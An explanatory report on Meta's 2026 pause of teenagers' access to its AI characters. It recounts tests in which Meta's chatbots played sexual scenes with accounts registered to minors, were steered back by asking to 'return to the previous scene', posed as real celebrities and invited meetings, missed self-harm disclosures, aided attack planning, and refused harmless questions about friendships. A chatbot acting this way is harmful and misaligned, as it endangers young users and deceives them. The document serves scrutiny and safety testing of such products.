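# Meta's January 2026 pause on teenagers' access to AI characters

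## What Meta's AI characters are and how teenagers came to use them

On January 23, 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready. It made the announcement in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), a post by Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot.

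An AI character is a chatbot with a persona, which includes a name, a profile picture, a manner of speaking and sometimes a celebrity's voice. People message it one to one, as they would a friend. Meta made some characters itself, and from 2024 its users made many more with a tool called AI Studio.

### From language model to persona

Meta's AI characters run on a large language model, software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper by Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta, describes what the model receives before each reply: a single text containing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the character's own instructions and the conversation so far, in that order. Changing the character's instructions turns the same model from a basketball pundit into a study coach. The version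 that ran in Meta's apps started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

The person who makes the character writes those instructions, with no programming. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), the maker starts with a short description of the character, from which the software generates a name, a tagline and four candidate portraits. The maker then adds rules on vocabulary, reply length and topics to refuse, along with sample dialogue to imitate and a welcome message. Long-term memory is on by default, so details from one chat can come up in later ones. The maker also sets the audience to "Only Me," "Close Friends" or "Everyone." Characters for friends or the public went through a review queue before going live. Private ones did not need publishing, although Nie and colleagues describe automatic safety checks whenever someone creates a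 character.

The characters differ from assistants mainly in the goal of their training. Developers of assistants want knowledgeable, truthful and harmless answers, while the character team set out to improve "user engagement breadth and depth," as Nie and colleagues put it. In each training cycle, Meta released a model and sampled the chats that followed, and annotators marked which of two possible replies was more engaging. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the engineers trained the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. They also trained classifiers to predict what users would do next, such as whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used that prediction to help select training examples.

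Meta then tested each new version against the current one for seven days on randomly chosen users. The tests measured breadth, the average share of measurement periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Of the eight versions that Meta deployed between the public launch and April 2025, seven improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was the twelfth version, which reduced depth by 2.9% after its training optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores. Characters also got better at staying in role, and their replies followed instructions 84.8% of the time, up from 59.2%.

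More engagement is not in itself evidence of harm, since people also spend longer with a good novel. The engineers describe filters that reject unsafe messages and replies, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system break its rules) before each release. But the numbers show that Meta was optimising for engagement, which a parent might not expect after seeing the assistant help with algebra.

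### Where people found them

Meta displayed its assistant prominently, building it into the search bar of its apps and putting a glowing blue and pink circle in the bottom right corner, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). People could also bring it into a group chat by typing its name. They talked to characters in private messages instead. The first characters had profiles on Instagram and Facebook, and people could message them on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Makers of later characters could list them for discovery on the same three messaging services, show them on an Instagram profile or share a link, but could not add them to group chats when AI Studio launched.

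Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by a US nonprofit that rates media for families, describes the AI characters on Instagram as mixed in with real accounts where users go to send direct messages. Teenagers on Instagram needed no new app or account to use the characters, unlike a service they would have to seek out and install.

### The launch in 2023 and AI Studio in 2024

Meta launched the assistant and the characters together on September 27, 2023 (Axios, *Meta debuts new AI assistant and chatbots*, 2023). The first 28 characters were available as a test version in the United States. In *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), Meta said it wanted to build more than "AIs that only answer questions." It had hired celebrities to play some of the personas so that chatting would feel familiar. The quarterback Tom Brady was Bru, a sports debater,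 the rapper Snoop Dogg was a Dungeon Master, and the YouTuber MrBeast was Zach, a teasing big brother. Meta's launch marketing already presented some characters as companions. The model Kendall Jenner was Billie, a "ride-or-die companion," and Meta billed another persona, Dylan, as a companion for Gen Z.

Meta's posts from the time show that the chatbots came out in 2023, but some later accounts give a different date. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, a report on documents from New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit, dates their release to early 2024.

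Meta's 2023 announcement included AI Studio, the platform on which it built its own characters and which it planned to open to others. It opened the platform in the United States on July 29, 2024. Meta (2024) wrote that anyone could now make a character from a template or from scratch and share it with followers, friends or the public. Its examples were mild: a chef's guide to eating like a local, a dog that gave affirmations and a stress ball named Sammy. Instagram creators could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer fans' messages, with a label on its replies. The handbook from the same month went a little further, with suggested uses that included role-playing games and characters that offer a space to vent or get support.

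Common Sense Media's testers later found "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach," both drawn from the 2023 cast, among the characters that Meta itself had made.

### How teenagers got access

Teenagers had access to the characters from the start, despite a senator's objection. On the day of the launch, Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Markey (2023) warned that companies like Meta risked repeating the harms of the past decade, especially to younger users, and called chatbots "a perfect example of these risks." Two years later, Markey's office, in *Senator Markey Urges Meta to No Longer Allow Minors to Use AI* (2025), summarized the letter as a request that Meta not release chatbots to teenagers, and said Meta had not complied.

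Meta's reply of October 25, 2023 is the clearest record of its policy at the time. Meta (2023) wrote that its generative AI features were for people aged 13 and up and brought "compelling value to all users of our services, including teens." The company considered it imperative to build its models on data from both teenagers and adults, so that the features would respond suitably to both. It promised to notify parents who used its supervision tools when their teenager first chatted with the assistant or a character. Markey had also asked whether Meta had researched the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users, and had requested a copy of any such research. Meta's answer listed safeguards and advisory councils but cited no study.

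Meta then narrowed this access in stages, which are only partly documented. In late 2024, according to employees and internal documents cited by The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg approved barring registered teen accounts from using characters made by other users. On April 29, 2025, days after the Journal reported sexual chats between Meta's bots and accounts registered to minors, reporters at the technology site 404 Media tried to open AI Studio from several accounts with under-18 birthdays and got an error page, while accounts with adult birthdays got in. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* shows that the block was in place by that morning, though it may have begun earlier. The block may also have been incomplete, because Common Sense Media, which tested after Meta had tightened its filters on sexual content, still described user-made characters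 among those that teenagers could talk to.

Mosseri and Wang wrote that by October 2025 teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, on topics such as education, sports and hobbies. Three months later, Meta suspended teenagers' access to this group, which was much smaller than the catalogue open to adults.

### Age 13, Teen Accounts and parental supervision

Meta allowed people aged 13 and over to use its AI features. Thirteen is a common threshold in American technology policy because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. In Meta's rules, a teenager is someone aged 13 to 17.

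Since September 2024, Meta has placed Instagram users in that age range in Teen Accounts by default. These accounts limit who can contact the teenager and what content appears, and anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta began extending Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025, starting with the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, according to its *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents*. In October 2025, Meta announced a new default setting guided by PG-13 film ratings, which users under 18 could not leave without a parent's consent. The timeline, which is not exhaustive, lists no Teen Account for WhatsApp, where people could also chat with AI characters.

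Parental supervision is an optional link between a parent's account and a teenager's, so it has no effect unless a family sets it up. Meta introduced it on Instagram in March 2022, on Messenger in June 2023 and on Facebook in November 2023. At first, parents could see how much time their child spent on Instagram and whom the child followed, and could set time limits. By October 2025 they could also see whether the child was chatting with AI characters, but Meta had not yet released its planned control for turning those chats off.

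Both systems depend on Meta knowing that a user is a teenager. A teenager who gave an adult's birthday at sign-up had an adult account and could use the characters available to adults, unless Meta's software classified them as a likely teenager. Meta began testing such software for Teen Accounts in the US in April 2025.

### Why a persona is a different kind of risk

Meta's product staff tried to steer people towards using the personas to plan holidays, talk about sports and get help with history homework, but the main use remained "companionship," The Wall Street Journal reported. A request for information usually ends once the user has an answer, while a conversation with a persona has no such stopping point, and the user may not want one. ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI*, available on Meta's Family Center site, covers travel planning, essays, image labels and stickers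 in its revision of April 29, 2025, but not companionship.

Another concern is that teenagers will become attached to the characters. Researchers call a one-sided bond with a celebrity or a fictional figure "parasocial," and most such bonds are harmless. But an AI character replies, at any hour, with details from last week's chat. Common Sense Media's testers received messages in which characters claimed to have seen them in the school hallway. How much this matters for adolescents was an open question when Meta released the product. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, who studies children's relationships with technology at the University of Michigan, told The Wall Street Journal that children's bonds with cartoon characters and smart speakers can become unhealthy, but that rigorous studies of AI personas were probably at least another year away. In 2025, both the case for caution and any confidence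 that the characters were safe therefore rested largely on analogy with older technologies.

Role-play also poses a technical problem, because Meta trained its model to stay in character. Annotators mildly challenged the model and marked replies that strayed from the persona, while engineers counted preachy replies and needless refusals as faults. When a teenager is in trouble, the model should step out of the story and say "stop, talk to an adult," but by those measures that reply is a defect. Meta's separate safety filters were supposed to resolve the conflict by rejecting unsafe messages whatever the persona, but they rely on warning signs in the text, which are easy to miss in fiction. Common Sense Media found that the filters sometimes missed a description of a teacher grooming a student because it lacked the explicit words that usually trigger them.

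The assistant is not clearly safer than the characters. It runs on the same kind of model, could speak in celebrities' voices, and also played romantic scenes with accounts registered to minors in the Journal's tests. Meta called those tests manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use its products. Common Sense Media judged both the assistant and the characters unfit for anyone under 18.

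### Timeline

- **September 27, 2023:** Meta launches the Meta AI assistant and 28 AI characters in the United States.
- **December 2023:** New Mexico sues Meta over child safety, by the date in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* (2026).
- **July 29, 2024:** Meta opens AI Studio to users in the United States.
- **September 2024:** Meta introduces Teen Accounts on Instagram.
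- **April 29, 2025:** 404 Media finds AI Studio closed to accounts with under-18 birthdays.
- **October 17, 2025:** Meta announces parental controls for AI characters.
- **January 23, 2026:** Meta announces the pause on teenagers' access to AI characters.
- **August 10, 2026:** Meta ends the creation and editing of characters in AI Studio; existing characters stay active.
- **August 2026:** The judgment in the New Mexico case restricts Meta's chatbots.
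- **October 5, 2026:** Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reports the arrival of parental supervision in that app.

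## Which features the pause stopped and which it left running

Meta announced the pause at 9 a.m. Pacific time on January 23, 2026, in four short paragraphs added to the top of a blog post from October 17, 2025. In the original post, Mosseri and Wang had set out their plans for parental controls. That text remained below the update, so parents could still read that teenagers had "a limited group of AI characters" to talk to.

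### The wording of the announcement

"We're temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally," Meta wrote. The word "existing" limits the pause to characters Meta was already running. Meta had begun work on a new version, to which the promised parental controls would apply. According to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026), the new version was for teenage users. Meta wrote more loosely of giving "people an even better experience," which could equally mean one new set of characters for everybody.

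The pause was to apply worldwide and "across our apps", which made it much broader than the parental controls. Meta had planned to release those controls first on Instagram, in English, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and they would have worked only if parents had set up supervision and chose to use them. The pause applied to every teenager Meta could identify, whatever their parents had done. Meta did not list the apps, and Reuters took the phrase to mean all of them. Meta's timeline showed no Teen Account for WhatsApp, and the update did not explain how the company would recognize teenagers there.

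Meta announced on January 23 that teenagers would lose access "starting in the coming weeks," which leaves room for a gradual rollout. The pause would last "until the updated experience is ready," but Meta gave no date. It also did not name any test that the new version had to pass, such as a safety evaluation or an outside review, so Meta alone decides when the characters are ready for teenagers.

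Meta paused access for "anyone who has given us a teen birthday" and for people who "claim to be adults but who we suspect are teens" based on its age prediction software. Teenagers whom the software fails to detect therefore keep access to the adult catalogue, and adults whom it misclassifies as teenagers lose the characters.

### What a 15-year-old could use before and after

By January 2026, a 15-year-old whose account showed their real birthday had already lost access to most of the AI characters that adults could use. The table compares the features available to that teenager just before the announcement with those available once the pause was in force.

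| Feature | Just before the pause | With the pause in force |
|---|---|---|
| Characters made by Meta | A limited group, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies | None |
| Characters made by users | AI Studio closed to under-18 accounts since April 2025 or earlier, though Common Sense Media still described some user-made characters as open to teenagers that August | None, and no way into AI Studio |
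| Meta AI assistant inside Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp | Open, with content limits for teenagers | Open, with content limits for teenagers |
| Separate Meta AI app | Open from age 13 | Assistant still open, characters closed |

Mosseri and Wang did not name the characters in the limited group or say who had made them, so the first two rows may overlap. Teenagers who had given their real birthday mainly lost characters that Meta had judged suitable for their age, since they were already supposed to be blocked from the riskier ones.

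The entry for the separate app is partly an inference. Meta exempted its assistant from the pause but didn't name that app. In October 2026, however, Hutchinson reported that the app had gained parental supervision so that parents could see which topics their children had raised. This would be pointless if teenagers couldn't use the app.

### When access ended

Meta has confirmed that the pause took effect, but neither its January update nor its later help page gives a date. The help page, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, is from about May 2026 and states that "Teens can only chat with Meta AI and not AI characters." Access therefore ended sometime between late January and about May, possibly at different times in different apps or countries.

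Neither describes what a blocked teenager saw. The nearest evidence is the error page that 404 Media got from AI Studio in April 2025, which began "Sorry, this page isn't available" and suggested a broken link or a deleted page. It did not mention age. If Meta used the same message in 2026, a teenager could easily have taken the block for a fault. Many may have seen no message, only a missing button, since Meta also wrote on the help page that it had removed the "entry points" to AI Studio for users under 18.

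It is even less clear whether teenagers could still open and read their old chats. Meta wrote that it had removed "new chats with AIs" for under-18 users, but it has not said on either page whether it deleted the old ones or what it did with the details that characters had stored about their users. Those details could include things teenagers had confided over months.

### The assistant stayed open

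Teenagers lost access to the AI characters but could still chat privately, one-to-one, with Meta's AI assistant in the same apps. In the January update, Meta described the assistant as a source of "helpful information and educational opportunities." Meta evidently expects teenagers to use it for more than homework. One of the sample prompts on its help page comes from a teenager who wants to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him. The page also has conversation starters for parents, which Meta wrote with the Cyberbullying Research Center. One is to ask teenagers whether they have ever turned to AI "because it just felt easier than asking a real person."

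Parents could not turn off the assistant. The October 2025 plan would let them switch off all one-to-one chats with characters, but not with the assistant. Meta's later additions, including the stricter content setting described in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), limit or report on chats with the assistant.

So a good deal depends on how the assistant behaves with teenagers, and several groups have tested that.

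### Common Sense Media's test in August 2025

Common Sense Media (2025) published the most detailed of these tests on August 28, 2025, five months before the pause. It judged Meta AI unfit for anyone under 18 and started a petition to keep children off Meta's AI companions. The testers used accounts with teenage ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a US Senate hearing that the nonprofit ran its chatbot tests with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation, and that the tests covered self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises.

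Common Sense Media's testing method is closer to role-playing a teenager than to running a standard benchmark. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, testers write prompts that resemble young people's questions, both as single messages and as longer exchanges. The longer exchanges matter because a chatbot may refuse a blunt request but still go along with a conversation that gradually leads to the same request.

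Some of Common Sense Media's testers told Meta AI that they were harming themselves and received no crisis resources. One wrote that a flower looked delicious and asked whether to eat it, and Meta AI agreed. It also helped plan an extreme diet. Yet it refused legitimate questions about friendships and growing up, which suggests that the filters were reacting to certain words rather than to what the user needed. Common Sense Media recommended replacing keyword-based filters with ones that account for context.

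The chatbot's memory made some of this worse. Meta AI saves notes on each user to personalize later chats, and the testers exported the notes from one wide-ranging conversation. The notes included the fictional girl's falling weight, her hunger and her wish to do a "cleanse", but not her love for her sister or that she liked history class. When the tester came back on the same account, Meta AI brought up the weight loss again.

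The test shows that the failures occurred in the live product, on accounts that Meta had every reason to treat as teenagers'. It does not show how often they occurred, because Common Sense Media presented examples its testers had elicited and gave no failure rates. The nonprofit also used "Meta AI" for both the whole product and the assistant, so it is not always clear which of the two produced a given reply. *Incident 1200*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the case, adds that the evidence came from structured testing and not from confirmed harm to an identified user. Still, given how many teenagers use these apps, missing a disclosure of self-harm is serious even if it is uncommon.

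Meta changed its rules the next day. *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (Zeff, 2025) reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch the company would now train its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance. The spokesperson called these changes interim. Zeff linked the decision to an earlier investigative report on Meta's safeguards for minors, so it was not only a response to Common Sense Media, but it addressed several of the failures that the testers had found.

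### Later tests

Common Sense Media tested Meta AI again that autumn, this time alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only on mental health. The testers used teenage accounts and turned on teen protections where a company offered them. Robbie Torney, who runs the nonprofit's AI programs, acknowledged that companies had worked on suicide prevention, but its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), published in November, found that the chatbots still missed warning signs of other conditions, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

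Eating disorders were on Meta's list of changes from August, so their appearance here is not encouraging. But the finding covers four chatbots together, so it does not establish that Meta's changes had failed or that Meta AI did worse than its rivals.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online harm, worked with CNN to compare ten popular chatbots in a test published on March 11, 2026. The researchers asked each chatbot for help planning a violent attack. They posed as 13-year-old boys, using one account in the United States and another in Ireland, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They collected more than 700 responses. Eight of the ten chatbots gave help, including school layouts and advice on where to buy weapons, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site.

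Meta AI and the search chatbot Perplexity were among the worst performers, assisting in virtually every interaction, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, which suggests that a better result was technically possible. Meta AI may have been running with all its protections for teenagers, but Meta's help page does not list violence among its examples of sensitive topics, which include suicide, eating disorders and romantic or sexual conversations.

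The study came out less than seven weeks after Meta's announcement, so some or all of the chats may have taken place before the pause began. This matters little for the assistant, which the pause did not change. The study's larger limitation is that it tested requests for help planning an attack. Very few teenagers make such requests, and a poor result on them is weak evidence of how the assistant responds to a lonely 14-year-old.

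Common Sense Media, whose test was closest to that situation, had not published a new evaluation of Meta AI by August 2026. The latest reviews on its site, dating back to January 22, covered Google Search, mental health apps, Claude and Grok. Its verdict on Meta's assistant therefore predates nearly all the protections Meta now describes.

### What separates an assistant from a character

In technical terms, the pause stopped surprisingly little. A character's persona is only text in the model's input, and a user can type similar text to the assistant. A teenager who asks the assistant to be a sarcastic older brother has in effect created a simple character without using AI Studio.

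Tests from before the August 2025 changes suggest that the assistant would go along with such requests. The Wall Street Journal's tests produced romantic scenes, and Common Sense Media reported that both Meta AI and its companions had joined in detailed role-play about drug use with teenage accounts. Meta's current rules prohibit romantic conversation with teenagers, so the assistant should refuse to play a teenager's boyfriend. The restrictions on Meta's help page cover subjects and tone but not role-play itself, so they do not appear to rule out playing an older brother. The later tests looked at mental health and violence, so they do not show whether the assistant will still take on a persona for a teenager.

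The characters and the assistant differ in ways that could matter to a 15-year-old. Characters came ready-made, in the same list as the teenager's friends, whereas a teenager using the assistant has to think of a role and ask for it. A character also stayed the same from one day to the next, while a role the user has improvised may not outlast the chat. And Meta had trained the model behind its characters to stay in role and keep people talking. Without these features, finding and keeping a companion takes more effort, which probably deters many people who would never have gone looking for one.

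The pause dealt with much of the danger if the main risk is that teenagers become attached to a particular character. It did much less if the main risk is a fluent chatbot that talks to teenagers in private and misses the signs of a crisis, because the cases of the flower, the forgotten sister and the attack plans did not require a persona. Common Sense Media took this second risk seriously enough to ask Meta, in August 2025, to remove all of Meta AI for users under 18 until it had rebuilt the safety systems, but Meta closed only the characters.

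## What the characters said to minors in reports and tests

The Wall Street Journal published the findings of its own test on April 26, 2025, four months before Common Sense Media published its results. Its reporters had begun testing Meta's chatbots that January, after hearing that company employees were worried about sexual conversations between the chatbots and underage users. They held hundreds of conversations over several months.

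The reporters tested both the Meta AI assistant and a wide range of user-made characters. Some of their test accounts had a 13-year-old's birthday, while in other chats the tester typed an age. Meta can automatically apply limits to an account with a teenager's birthday, but if a user with an adult birthday types that she is 14, the model or a filter has to detect that from the text.

### What the Journal's testers got

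The assistant took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It routinely made the user's age part of the story, including plans to keep the parents from finding out.

The assistant could also speak in the voices of celebrities, including the actresses Kristen Bell and Judi Dench and the wrestler John Cena. According to people familiar with the deals, Meta had paid celebrities up to seven figures for their voices and assured them that it would not use the voices in sexual conversations. In Cena's voice, the assistant asked a user who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl whether she was ready, then described a graphic sexual scene. Some chats in Bell's voice drew on her role as a princess in a Disney children's film. Disney said it had never authorized this and demanded that Meta stop.

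In another chat, the tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in after an encounter with a 17-year-old fan. The reply, again in Cena's voice, described an arrest for statutory rape and the end of his career. The Journal took this as a sign that the bots knew the behaviour was wrong. It may show only that the model had learned from its training text that such a scene depicts a crime, and that nothing in Meta's system used that information to trigger a refusal.

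The assistant often refused or tried to steer the story toward something harmless, such as building a snowman. Testers could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

The Journal also reviewed user-made characters that Meta had approved and recommended as "popular." The vast majority would play out sexual scenarios with adults, and some steered the chat that way themselves. Several were presented as minors. One, presented as a 12-year-old boy, promised an adult man that it would not tell its parents about their relationship. Another, presented as a high-school junior, claimed to be from the reporter's city and proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. After he told it he was 43, it continued into a romantic story.

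The Journal wrote that both the assistant and the user-made characters would have sexual conversations with underage users. But its clearest examples from accounts registered to minors involve the assistant, while its most detailed examples of user-made characters involve adults talking to a supposed child. One possible reason is that a block on registered teen accounts using these characters, which Zuckerberg had approved in late 2024, was already partly in force when the tests began. Some of the strongest evidence concerns the assistant, which Meta left open to teenagers in January 2026.

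### Meta's objection that the tests were manufactured

A Meta spokesman told the Journal that the use it described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." He said the company had nonetheless taken further measures against people who wanted to spend hours manipulating its products. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta did not deny that its chatbots had behaved this way.

The spokesman claimed that such chats are rare and take a lot of effort to produce. The Journal's tests cannot show whether they are rare, because its reporters were looking for failures and did not say how many of their hundreds of conversations went wrong.

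The second claim is much weaker. One Meta employee had written in an internal note that, in several red-teaming examples, "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules," even after the user gave an age of 13. A curious 13-year-old would think to ask a chatbot to return to the previous scene, which takes a few seconds and no technical skill.

Meta has since used a similar method. Hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex, according to a WIRED investigation summarized in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026). These tests are no better than the Journal's at showing what ordinary teenagers do, but Meta presumably paid for them because it thought posing as a teenager could reveal something about a chatbot.

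Meta changed its products after the Journal sent it the findings. For accounts registered to teenagers, it made a separate version of the assistant that would not go beyond kissing. It also sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. The teenage version still allowed some romance with a 13-year-old, and Meta did not promise to train its AI to avoid this until that August.

The fix also seems to have depended on the user's registered birthday. In tests shortly before publication, the assistant often still allowed sexual role-play when the user merely said they were underage. In one of these chats, it played a track coach in a relationship with a middle-school student.

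Meta was slower to act on the user-made characters. The Journal had given Meta transcripts from a sexualized schoolgirl persona in February, and that character was still available two months later. Some other characters that had been minors now described themselves as "ageless," though not always.

### Characters that imitated real celebrities

Cena, Bell and Dench had agreed to lend Meta their voices, but other characters imitated celebrities without their permission. At the end of August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others. People had shared these characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

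During several weeks of testing by Reuters, the characters often insisted that they were the real performers, routinely made sexual advances and invited the test user to meet. When asked for intimate pictures, the adult characters produced photorealistic ones.

One of the publicly available characters imitated a 16-year-old film actor. When Reuters asked for a picture of him at the beach, the character generated a lifelike image of the boy without a shirt and added a flirtatious comment. In the exchanges Reuters published, no user gives a teenage age, so they are poor evidence of how these characters treated teenagers. They do show that the system could produce a suggestive image of a real child in response to a simple request.

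The celebrity characters are also evidence of how well Meta's checks worked. Public characters were supposed to pass a review before they went live, and a reviewer could easily spot a famous singer's name. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the rules prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters if they carried a parody label. Reuters found some without the label. Stone also said that Meta's tools should not have created intimate images of adult celebrities or any pictures of child celebrities, and he blamed the lingerie pictures on failures to enforce the company's policy.

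Users had made many of these characters, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had created at least three, including two of Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton, along with several sexual personas not based on celebrities. Stone said that she had made them as part of product testing. Yet her characters were on the open platform, and their counters showed more than 10 million interactions in total.

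Meta removed the employee's characters soon after Reuters began trying them and deleted about a dozen celebrity characters shortly before the story came out. Stone would not comment on the removals.

The celebrities may have a legal claim. Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford, told Reuters that California prohibits using a person's name or likeness for commercial advantage unless the result is entirely new, and he doubted that these characters were. For teenagers, the more serious problem is that the characters claimed to be real people and suggested meeting. At least one user acted on such an invitation. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems fell and died on his way to meet a Meta character that had invited him to New York. The character was a variant of Billie, the persona that Meta had built with Kendall Jenner.

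### Meta's own red-teaming in June 2025

The only percentages in this body of evidence come from Meta itself. They appear in an internal red-teaming report dated June 6, 2025, which became public in February 2026, when the computer scientist Damon McCoy presented it at New Mexico's child-safety trial against the company. Meta's testers had recorded how often a chatbot product broke the company's content rules in three areas:

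| Area tested | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy, a New York University professor who co-directs the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, appeared as an expert witness for the state. According to the group's *C4D and the Courts*, he had already worked on research into where Instagram fell short of its promises to protect children. He therefore knew the subject well but was not a neutral witness.

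NYU Tandon, his university's engineering school, summed up the results in *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, writing that the chatbots "violated content policies up to 67% of the time." The figure does not mean that two out of three conversations went wrong, though a reader could easily take it that way.

The failure rate is the share of the testers' adversarial prompts (ones written to provoke a forbidden reply), or of conversations built from them, that got such a reply. It is the chance of a forbidden reply when someone is trying to get one.

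The share of ordinary chats that go wrong also depends on how often people write anything like the test prompts. If *a* is the share of chats that resemble them, *f* the failure rate on those chats and *g* the failure rate on all others, then:

overall failure rate = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *g*

The 54.8% failure rate on prompts about suicide and self-harm is compatible with a very low overall failure rate, but also with a large number of bad conversations. Suppose that one chat in 2,000 (an invented number) resembles those prompts, that 54.8% of those chats fail, and that no others do. About one chat in 3,650 would then fail overall, which is roughly 2,740 failures in ten million chats.

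Even *f* may not carry over to real users. Professional testers are better than most teenagers at finding weak spots and often keep prompts that have worked before, which raises the rate. But a teenager could also encounter failures without looking for them, since Common Sense Media's testers found that Meta AI could miss plain statements from users that they were hurting themselves.

The percentages also don't show how many prompts Meta used, whether the test accounts belonged to teenagers or how serious each violation was. An early version may lack filters that the finished product would have. The rates are therefore much more useful for comparing versions of a product on the same prompts than for comparing Meta with its competitors.

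Still, I would not want to see a rate of two thirds for child sexual exploitation in any product close to release, and I doubt any parent would.

 The date matters too. Meta wrote the report about six weeks after it had told the Journal that it was taking additional measures.

### Which product Meta had tested

Meta says the product in the report was never launched. McCoy linked his testimony to AI Studio, which was already open to the public. He also told the court that internal documents showed Meta had released its chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*).

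The public accounts do not establish which product and version the testers examined. If they examined AI Studio as the public knew it, Meta's statement is wrong. But if they examined a new model or feature that Meta intended for AI Studio and then held back, McCoy could be right that it was connected to AI Studio and Meta could be right that it was not launched. Axios' story is now headlined *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), while the NYU page preserves an earlier headline that did not mention an unreleased product. The change fits Meta's version but does not prove it.

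Until someone does, the three percentages should not be treated as measuring the characters that teenagers used. If Meta did withhold the product, the report is an example of red-teaming before a release, so it is a poor illustration of McCoy's wider complaint about untested launches, though that complaint could still be true of AI Studio.

The dispute has less bearing on whether Meta knew its chatbots could fail in this way. According to the employee's note in the Journal, red-teamers got inappropriate replies after giving an age of 13. The Journal's reporters got the same result from the live assistant.

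### Misuse by adults and adolescents

In May 2026 the New Mexico court also heard testimony about chatbots from Brian Levine, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts and an expert on online child exploitation. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) summarizes it in one sentence of paragraph 33. Levine explained how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualized interactions, and what dangers this poses to users under 18. The paragraph contains no examples or numbers. It supports the view that such misuse is possible and dangerous, which the Journal's tests had already made plausible, but it doesn't show how common the misuse is.

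The court answered Meta's objection about manufactured tests by saying that Meta should have expected users to treat the chatbots mischievously or maliciously. It noted that Meta had spent considerable time at trial on how often adolescents get around its safety tools, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use the chatbots as instructed. The court's view seems right, because a company that designs for teenagers has to plan for those who test limits, even if only a minority do.

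Levine had also testified before the jury in February, though Yuan (2026), in *Meta's failure to prevent child sexual exploitation 'systemic'*, reports nothing about chatbots from that testimony. He argued that Meta had often acted on child safety only after outside pressure. Meta's lawyer, Leslie Pope, asked whether he would not want a company to take criticism seriously, whatever its source. She also pressed him to name a company that did better, but got no answer.

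Meta limited the assistant after the Journal sent its findings and deleted celebrity characters when Reuters was about to publish. This was better than ignoring the reporters, but it means the failures stayed in the product until an outsider found them.

The reporter Jeff Horwitz wrote both the Journal investigation and the Reuters story on celebrities, and Levine, the court expert, had shared research with him for an earlier article about Instagram. These three sources are therefore less independent of one another than they appear. Common Sense Media's tests, which used teenage accounts and a different method, are a more useful check, and they also found serious failures.

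### How often this happened to real teenagers

Nobody outside Meta can say how many real teenagers had such conversations. The Journal and Reuters used test accounts, the red-teamers wrote their own prompts, and the court's summary of Levine's testimony gives no count. *Incident 1040* in the AI Incident Database, which records the Journal's findings, also attributes them to third-party testing.

The 10 million interactions with the Meta employee's characters are weak evidence of how many minors used them, because Reuters did not break the number down by age and one long conversation might account for hundreds of interactions.

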